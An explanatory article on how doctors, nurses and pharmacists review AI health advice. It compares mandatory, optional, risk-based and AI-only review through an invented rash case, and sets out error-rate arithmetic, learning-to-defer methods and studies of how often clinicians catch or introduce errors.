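# Professional review of AI health advice: when it protects patients and when it delays or denies care

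## What does professional review of AI health advice consist of?

In professional review of AI health advice, a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, checks what an AI system has produced about someone's health. The reviewer can approve the output, edit it, withhold it or escalate the case to someone more qualified. The output may be a likely diagnosis, a reading of a scan, a renewed prescription or a suggestion about where to seek care. For example, an AI tool in the NHS App, the English health service's app for patients, will direct people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department, according to *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026). This is called triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it.

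In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but doubts how much this improves safety. Review by a doctor can mean that the patient waits until a doctor has approved the answer, or that the patient gets the answer at once and a doctor reads a few transcripts at the end of the month.

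### One rash under four arrangements

Ruth, an invented patient, has had a spreading red ring on her calf for four days. On Sunday evening she describes it to an AI service and uploads a photo. The AI asks about itching, fever, pets and recent travel, then produces a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. It lists ringworm first, eczema second and early Lyme disease last. Ringworm is a fungal infection that a pharmacy cream usually clears. Lyme disease is a bacterial infection from tick bites that can spread to the joints, nerves and heart if it isn't treated with antibiotics. In this example Ruth has Lyme disease, so the AI has ranked the wrong condition first.

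Under **mandatory review**, no output reaches the patient or takes effect until a professional has approved it. On Sunday night Ruth sees only a notice that a doctor will look at her case. On Monday morning the doctor opens the photo, the conversation, the ranked list and a draft reply that recommends the cream. The doctor notices a camping trip mentioned in the conversation, discards the draft, and either prescribes antibiotics or phones Ruth to ask more, so she never sees the ringworm answer. If the doctor overlooks the camping trip, Ruth gets the wrong answer half a day later, with a doctor's approval.

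*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of this kind, g-AMIE, which was tested with actors playing patients. One program takes the history while another checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then drafts a message to the patient and a note with four standard parts: what the patient reports, what someone has observed or measured, the assessment and the plan. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Curai Health, a commercial service, advertises a similar sequence in *An online doctor visit AI plus real clinicians*, with an AI intake of about two minutes and a clinician who reviews every case within 60 minutes, before the care plan goes out.

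With **optional review**, Ruth gets the list and the advice about the cream on Sunday night, and a doctor learns of her case only if she presses a button to see one. Doctronic, an American service, works this way. Its free chat ends with possible diagnoses, their probabilities and likely treatments, and a video visit costs $39 without insurance. The physician receives the AI's summary before the visit. This safeguard depends on Ruth suspecting that something is wrong, and a plausible answer about ringworm gives her little reason to.

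Under **context-dependent review**, a rule based on risk, uncertainty or type of case determines which outputs a professional checks. For example, the service might hold back every case with a fever, a rash on the face or a possible tick bite. Ruth's case would then wait for the doctor if she mentioned the camping trip. But the rule can only use what the AI has recorded, so if she forgot to mention the trip, the advice about the cream would reach her unchecked on Sunday.

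The NHS in England uses such a rule for suspected skin cancer, based on both the AI's output and the patient's skin colour. After a family doctor makes an urgent referral, DERM, an AI made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of the lesions. A dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels cancerous or pre-cancerous, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS. Patients with a benign result leave the urgent pathway with written advice. For patients with black or brown skin, however, a professional also reviews benign results while the NHS gathers more evidence, because skin cancer is rarer in these groups and DERM's performance in them is less certain.

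Other rules set the level of review by task instead of by patient. *From Algorithm to Bedside* proposes a traffic-light system for clinicians. Drafts of patient leaflets would get ordinary professional checks, diagnostic suggestions would require human review and local testing, and autonomous diagnosis or prescribing would be prohibited without formal evidence and governance.

In **AI-only operation**, the output takes effect without a professional checking that case. Ruth gets her answer on Sunday, perhaps with a prescription already at the pharmacy. Services are moving in this direction. Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, reported in November that Utah now lets an app diagnose acne and send prescriptions to pharmacies without a doctor's visit. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients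 alone*, reports that DERM is starting to discharge patients with harmless lesions whom no dermatologist has seen, in all 18 NHS trusts of South East England. This is AI-only operation for the discharged patients, even though the same service sends others to a dermatologist, because the label applies to each case and one service can contain several arrangements.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false positives

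How well a rule like Ruth's works depends on how well the AI separates dangerous cases from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the condition.

If 20 of 1,000 people with rashes like Ruth's have Lyme disease, an AI with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of them and misses two. With a specificity of 95%, it clears 931 of the 980 people without Lyme disease and wrongly flags 49. A doctor who checks only the flagged cases reads 67 instead of 1,000, and about three in four of those are false alarms. The doctor never sees the other 933 cases, which include the two the AI missed, so reviewing the flagged cases more carefully would not help those two people.

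In another group of patients, where only two in 1,000 had Lyme disease, an equally accurate AI would still raise about 50 false alarms and detect at most two real cases.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

People often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association calls the idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. The phrase combines several choices that a service has to make separately.

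One difference between forms of review is whether the professional looks at the advice before or after its release. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test based on what happens if the human does nothing. If nothing goes out, the human is a gate. If the output goes out anyway, and the human only had the power to stop or change it, the human is a switch. For example, if Ruth's doctor must press "approve" before an answer is sent, Ruth is left waiting on a busy night. If the answer is sent unless the doctor objects within an hour, on the same night she gets an answer that nobody has read.

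Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals includes both kinds of timing. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. Review after release is useful when harm builds slowly. A doctor who reads Ruth's case on Tuesday can still ring her, and two days of the wrong cream will have done her little harm. There is much less time to correct a wrong dose of a blood thinner that a patient swallows the same evening.

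Whether review is live or asynchronous is a separate choice from when the advice is released, though the two are easy to confuse. A live reviewer follows the conversation and can interrupt to ask Ruth whether she has walked through long grass. In asynchronous review, the professional checks the case after the AI's conversation with the patient, so the doctor need not be free at the same time as Ruth but has to contact her again to learn anything new. Papers use "asynchronous" in incompatible ways. In Vedadi and colleagues' work, the asynchronous physician still decides before the patient hears anything. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to systems that act first and have staff look later. A hospital that buys "asynchronous oversight" should ask whether staff review each case before or after the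 system acts.

Reviews also differ in how many cases they cover. A clinic that reads 50 of every 1,000 transcripts, picked at random, learns roughly how often the AI goes wrong and can correct it or switch it off, but nobody checks the advice given to the other 950 patients. Sampling mostly protects future patients, whereas reviewing every case is meant to protect the patient receiving the advice. A clinic can also learn about errors before any patient relies on the AI. In what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, the AI runs on real cases in the background, and staff compare its logged outputs with what happened to the patients but don't use those outputs in anyone's care.

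Reviewers also differ in what they are allowed to do. Suppose a patient does have ringworm, and the doctor agrees with the cream but wants to add a warning to come back if the ring keeps growing. A doctor who can only approve or reject the answer must either release it incomplete or discard a mostly good one. The physicians who used g-AMIE could rewrite the note and the drafted message. Review becomes **mediation** when the reviewer also decides how to word and explain a finding to the patient or family. Ruth's doctor might replace "Lyme disease, 20%" with two sentences on why it makes sense to treat a possible tick bite now. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, see a particular need for mediation in radiology because patients who question a chatbot about their scans can misread indeterminate findings.

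A reviewer with formal powers may still have only twenty seconds per case, no access to the conversation, or no real freedom to disagree. This is **nominal review**, which exists on paper but has too little time, information or authority behind it to change the result. Toro-Tobon gives an example in which a specialist has real authority, but using it takes more work than agreeing with the AI. The specialist looks at a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, justifying the lack of a biopsy, reassuring the patient, and facing liability if the AI was right.

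### Checking an AI and deciding with its help

So far the AI has answered first and the doctor has checked the answer. Ruth might instead go to a clinic where a doctor examines her calf, asks about ticks and forms an opinion before looking at the AI's assessment of the photo. The doctor then makes a diagnosis, using the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes radiologists who work this way. They rely mainly on their own judgement, weigh the AI's output against the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and may accept, reject or ignore it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* gives the two roles separate levels. At one level, software marks features on an X-ray for the dentist to judge. At the next, it recommends a diagnosis or plan for the dentist to approve or reject.

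Evidence about one reviewing role may not apply to another. Good results from doctors who examine patients themselves and consult an AI do not show that a doctor skimming finished answers will catch the bad ones. Skimming is attractive because it is faster, but the doctor starts from the AI's conclusion and so is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence or one's own judgement. Baum and Laux make the related point that a human's value as an independent check often depends on whether that person forms a judgement separately from the machine or through it, even though the approval button is the same in both cases.

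Many services fall somewhere in between. Curai Health says its clinicians make every care decision, so they do more than approve an AI's diagnosis, but they usually decide from an intake the AI conducted. If the AI never asked Ruth about travel, the clinician would have to notice the missing question. A Doctronic physician does meet the patient on video, after reading the AI's summary.

### The two worries

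The case for review begins with patients like Ruth, who cannot tell that their AI is wrong. If nobody qualified checks the answer, the error reaches her, and the same fault can reach everyone else with a similar rash. Doctors had this worry about Utah's renewals. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for a halt to the programme, citing medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs.

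The case against requiring review is that it can leave some patients with no advice at all. If the law or the service insists on a reviewer and none is available, a man who actually has ringworm and has no doctor gets nothing, even though the AI would have answered him correctly. Reviewers are scarce in many places. Patients can wait months for a dermatologist, according to WPXI's *Researchers testing new way to get skin diagnosis* (2026). In England, family doctors made more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of those patients did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Some of them presumably had cancer, so waiting carries medical risks too. Nonalgorithmic, though unenthusiastic about automatic renewals, grants that a one-minute renewal matters to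 a person without a car, time off work or a doctor nearby.

One compromise is to tie review to risk. *Balancing Innovation and Control* says that human oversight of every output is neither practical nor necessary, and proposes oversight in proportion to the possible harm. AMIA likewise asks for more human oversight where the risk is higher. But a person or a rule has to recognise the risky case beforehand, and Ruth's case looked like ringworm. Even requiring review helps her only if the doctor who opens her case on Monday notices the camping trip, and it can hurt other patients if doctors change correct answers.

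## When does a reviewer reduce errors, and when does a reviewer add them?

A doctor who checks an AI's answers can correct a wrong one, as Ruth's doctor does after noticing the camping trip. The doctor can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, for example by giving antibiotics to a man who only has ringworm. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the doctor does each, and on how many of the AI's answers are wrong to begin with.

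Let p be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) and s the wrong-change rate (the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong). The errors that remain after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer did not correct and the right outputs that the reviewer made wrong.

Error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

If the AI's error rate is p, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and makes a share s of its right answers wrong, then review removes pc errors per answer and adds (1 − p)s. The two are equal when p = s/(c + s), which is the break-even error rate. Review reduces errors overall when the AI errs more often than that, and increases them when it errs less often.

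Suppose a reviewer fixes half of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the AI has a 20% error rate, it gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong. The reviewer fixes 100 of those and spoils 40 of the 800 right answers, which reduces the total to 140 errors, or 14%. If the AI has a 4% error rate, it gets 40 answers wrong. The same reviewer fixes 20 of those but spoils 48 of the 960 right answers, which raises the total to 68 errors, or 6.8%. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but the second AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer adds errors whenever the AI's error rate is below 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

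Even if the AI made no errors, this reviewer would introduce them into 5% of its answers. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the wrong-change rate (s) to the catch rate (c), so better reviewing lowers it. Halving the wrong-change rate to 2.5% would lower it to 4.8%, as would doubling the catch rate to 100%. It may be easier to discourage needless changes than to find a reviewer who misses nothing. But if a service makes every change laborious, reviewers will probably also let more wrong answers through, as in Toro-Tobon's example of the thyroid nodule.

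### Weighing errors by harm

The formula counts a needless phone call and a missed case of Lyme disease as one error each. Suppose that 10 of the more accurate AI's 40 errors are dangerous and 30 are minor. The reviewer catches 8 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the minor ones, which is half overall, and adds 48 minor errors, such as unnecessary appointments. The number of errors still rises from 40 to 68, but only two of them are dangerous. If one dangerous error does as much harm as ten minor ones, total harm falls from 130 units to 86. Review reduces total harm in this example as long as a dangerous error is more than 4.5 times as bad as a minor one.

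Whether review is justified depends heavily on which errors the reviewer adds. If five of the 48 new errors were dangerous, review would be justified only if a dangerous error were more than ten times as bad as a non-dangerous one. If eight were dangerous, review would not be justified, however much weight dangerous errors were given.

Researchers can estimate such weights from doctors' decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists how likely a finding was on a chest X-ray and whether they would follow it up. The median radiologist's choices implied that a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of two would not justify review in the example above, though an untreated infection that can reach the heart surely deserves a higher one.

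### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The 4% error rate is an average, and the AI's errors may be concentrated in cases it can identify as uncertain. Suppose the AI flags the 200 cases in 1,000 where its confidence is lowest, and it errs in 16% of these and 1% of the other 800. The reviewer is the same as before.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 200 flagged cases | Errors in the other 800 | Overall error rate |
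|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 32 | 8 | 4% |
| Review of every case | 24.4 | 43.6 | 6.8% |
| Review of flagged cases only | 24.4 | 8 | 3.24% |

Reviewing only the flagged cases leaves fewer errors than reviewing every case or none, because the AI's error rate is above the 9.1% break-even rate in the flagged group and far below it in the rest. Reviewing the other 800 cases would remove four errors and add almost 40.

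The result rests on two assumptions, either of which can fail. The first is that the AI's uncertainty signal is informative. If the AI flagged cases at random, the flagged fifth would contain only eight of the 40 errors, and reviewing it would raise the overall error rate to 4.56%. Review reduces errors only if the flagged fifth contains at least 19 of the 40. Even with a useful flag, the AI's confident mistakes go unreviewed, and Ruth's could be one of them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites Fanconi and van der Schaar, who found that using a model's confidence to decide which medical questions to pass on did not improve cost-efficiency.

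The other assumption is that the catch rate c and the wrong-change rate s stay the same when the reviewer sees only flagged cases. But a blurry photo is hard for both the AI and the dermatologist. If the catch rate in the flagged group fell to 30% and the wrong-change rate rose to 10%, the overall error rate with selective review would be 4.72%, which is worse than with no review.

A message that the AI has withheld its prediction can itself change a clinician's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all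 the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians working without AI failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. This rose to 41% when they saw the wrong prediction and 42% when they saw a message in its place. Hiding the wrong predictions therefore did not reduce undertreatment, but it did lower unnecessary treatment from 55% to 41%, about the level without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, but the study was too small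 to test that difference reliably.

These clinicians were making treatment decisions, not approving finished answers, so the numbers cannot go directly into the formula. They are still a good reason to measure c and s on flagged cases, with reviewers who know the cases are flagged.

### Learning to defer

A flag based on the AI's uncertainty ignores how good the doctor is. In an approach Chow studied in 1970, the machine gets a fixed penalty for not answering, so it answers whenever it is confident enough. Learning to defer, which *L2D-Clinical* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing later, in 2018, trains a system to choose which cases go to a person, using records of how both the AI and the person did on earlier cases. Under this approach, an unsure AI should keep a case if the doctor would do even worse, and a fairly confident AI should hand it over if the doctor is almost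 never wrong about cases of that kind.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this with a small change to an ordinary classifier. For one finding on a chest X-ray, it works as follows:

1. Collect past X-rays, each with the correct answer and the answer that a radiologist gave.
2. Take a model that scores "present" and "absent", and add a third output, "defer". Convert the three scores into shares that add up to one.
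3. Train the model to keep a penalty small. For each X-ray the penalty is −log(share of the correct answer). If the radiologist was right about that X-ray, add −log(share of "defer").
4. For a new X-ray, pick the output with the largest share. If that is "defer", the radiologist decides.

The extra penalty in step 3 pushes the model to defer on the kinds of X-ray the radiologist reads well. When the radiologist was wrong, only the correct answer is rewarded. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that solves this training problem optimally follows the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the radiologist is at least as likely to be right as the AI.

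If e is the radiologist's chance of being right, then at the optimum the share of each answer is its probability of being correct divided by 1 + e, and the share of "defer" is e divided by 1 + e. If the AI gives "present" a 70% chance and the radiologist reads 90% of such images correctly, the shares are 0.37 for "present", 0.16 for "absent" and 0.47 for "defer", so the case goes to the radiologist. If the AI gave "present" a 95% chance, its share would be 0.50, above the 0.47 for "defer", and the AI would keep the case.

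This is the same break-even comparison, made for each type of case instead of for the average. Here the radiologist makes the decision instead of reviewing the AI's answer, so the radiologist's own error rate replaces p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s. A doctor can also be worth asking when no improvement to the AI would help, because, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out, the expert may know things that the classifier cannot access.

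Raghu and colleagues had earlier trained the AI on its own and then compared its confidence with an estimate of the expert's. Training both parts together lets the model be less accurate on images that the radiologist reads well and more accurate on the others. In tests on chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag's method did better than the separate approach on all five findings. But the radiologist was simulated. In the main test, it was always right when the X-ray showed a medical device and right 70% of the time otherwise, and real radiologists' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern.

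Results with real readings are more mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A classic learning-to-defer system, which chose between the two for each case, also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human.

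That is a large gain, but it may not carry over to a clinic. The researchers had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one combined expert, and a patient normally gets one radiologist. A version given only the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did just as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning who is better at which finding, and a hospital could write that down as a short list of rules.

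In screening, Google DeepMind (2023) reports that its system CoDoC, which chooses between an AI's reading and a clinician's, cut false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms in a hypothetical scenario. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* describes a system for lung scans that operators can tune towards fewer missed cancers or fewer false alarms, which is a practical way to apply harm weights. A rule that always picks the most accurate person could send one doctor more cases than anyone could read, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits each expert's load.

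### The human or the AI, but rarely both

The 324 X-rays come from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who asked whether an accurate AI should help radiologists or replace them on some cases. They recruited 227 professional radiologists and varied whether each one saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI used only the image. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

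The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history did help, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

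Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own opinion were based partly on the same image. For example, a radiologist might suspect pneumonia because of a faint shadow and become more confident when the AI also predicts it, even though that prediction is based only on the same shadow.

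The researchers then calculated the best way to assign cases. Their rule used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to assign it to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They weighed the harm of wrong decisions against a cost of $10 for each case a radiologist read. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if the harm of a missed finding is valued at less than $100. If that value is high enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate assignment reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

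This counts against the common assumption that a human and an AI together must be safer than either alone, but it doesn't show that they can't be. If the radiologists had combined the two sources of information correctly, the best rule would have sent far more cases to a radiologist with AI, so training them to do this might change the result. The analysis also considered each finding separately, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

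The best division of work also shifts as AI improves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied people who checked whether statements were true, with predictions from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than using the AI alone.

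In medicine, as in fact-checking, it becomes harder for a reviewer to reduce errors as the AI gets more accurate, although a doctor may have information about a patient that no model has. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer makes fewer than about one in 200 of the right answers wrong.

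## How often do professionals catch a wrong AI output?

Researchers can measure how often professionals catch AI errors by giving them a set of AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong, and counting how often they reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. Catch rates range from about 20% to 90% and seem to depend mostly on the reviewer's experience and on how plainly the case contradicts the AI.

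### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding is, which guides the decision on whether to do a biopsy. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

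When the AI suggested the right category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When the AI suggested a wrong category, inexperienced radiologists chose the right one 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8%, and very experienced radiologists 45.5%.

A hospital can't infer its own catch rate from these figures. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The researchers chose the mistakes, which may have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Someone who meets an error in almost every third case has more reason to become suspicious than someone who has seen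 a hundred good suggestions in a row, so the catch rate in practice could be even lower. But radiologists may check more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the result. The researchers compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings, so the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did measure unaided performance. It used written cases of acute respiratory failure, as did the same team's later study of withheld predictions. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with it, and that a deliberately biased model made the predictions in three of those six. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm* that the biased predictions lowered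 the 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

Some of the clinicians also saw explanations, images highlighting what the model was relying on, that could have exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images clearly showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians who saw them still did not recover from the drop in accuracy.

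Later studies suggest that experience can protect reviewers better than it did in the mammography experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Some of the AI's alerts marked harmless blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

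*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either reasonable or badly wrong. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. For those in their last two years, the figure fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

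The senior trainees probably had an easier task than the radiologists in the mammography study. The trainees read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. A trainee who knew what the description meant could see at once that the number didn't fit. The radiologists had to find the contradiction in the image themselves.

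### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

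Doctors who received unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice included planted errors. Both figures cover all six cases, although only three were altered to contain errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors who received wrong advice were right on about 62% of the altered ones. That is higher than any group's catch rate in the mammography study, but it is a rough estimate from a small trial. As Sánchez notes, the trial also does not show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

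Doctors can make the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

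The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. But the 38.8% is informative on its own, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead doctors too. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone is unlikely to catch it, even if the AI has little influence on them.

Doctors may defer to human experts as well as to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Asking a colleague for a second opinion may therefore carry the same risk as asking an AI.

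### Drafted messages and errors in working clinics

Some health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and sends it. This is one of the most ordinary forms of mandatory review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, doctors rarely used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use.

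Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. The drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

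A high editing rate doesn't mean that reviewers catch most errors. A doctor who shortens a draft and makes it sound friendlier has edited it, even if it still recommends ibuprofen to someone who takes a blood thinner. To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers have to know which drafts were wrong and count how many reached patients with the error intact.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Expert reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of 1,469 visits. The harmful advice also appeared in the final record of 67 of these visits, so clinicians kept it out of the other 48, or 42%. This is close to the result for very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, but here the errors were the AI's own and the patients were real.

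An entry in the record doesn't prove that the patient was harmed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant effect of the AI on how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the researchers considered related to it. But clinicians caught only 42% of the recommendations that reviewers considered harmful, and at that rate a service that relied on clinicians to stop them would let through more than half.

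### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct advice. In the mammography study, even the very experienced radiologists chose a different category 17.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. Some of these changes may not matter much, because it is easy to disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. At face value, though, reviewers who catch 45.5% of wrong suggestions and change 17.7% of correct ones reduce errors only if the AI is wrong more than 28% of the time.

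In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did much better alone. Sánchez says this may be because the doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test that explanation.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in one experiment. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with images. Some radiologists worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, in one of three formats. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the AI's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. The ranges show how the rate varied with whether the accompanying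 explanation was right or wrong.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Rejected a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranked list did worst on both counts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing. This matters for services like the one Ruth used, which present their answers in this form. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis may have replaced it with another wrong one, so the catch rates in this experiment were at most 69–75% for the single diagnosis, 20–37% for the list and 70% for the step-by-step reasoning.

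### Do explanations help?

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate in this experiment, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. The results only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, but they rejected fewer right ones. The model also happened to be more accurate in this format, with 80% of its diagnoses right instead of 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

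So the reasoning may have worked mainly by persuading doctors. That is useful if the AI is usually right, but it does little to help doctors catch a wrong diagnosis.

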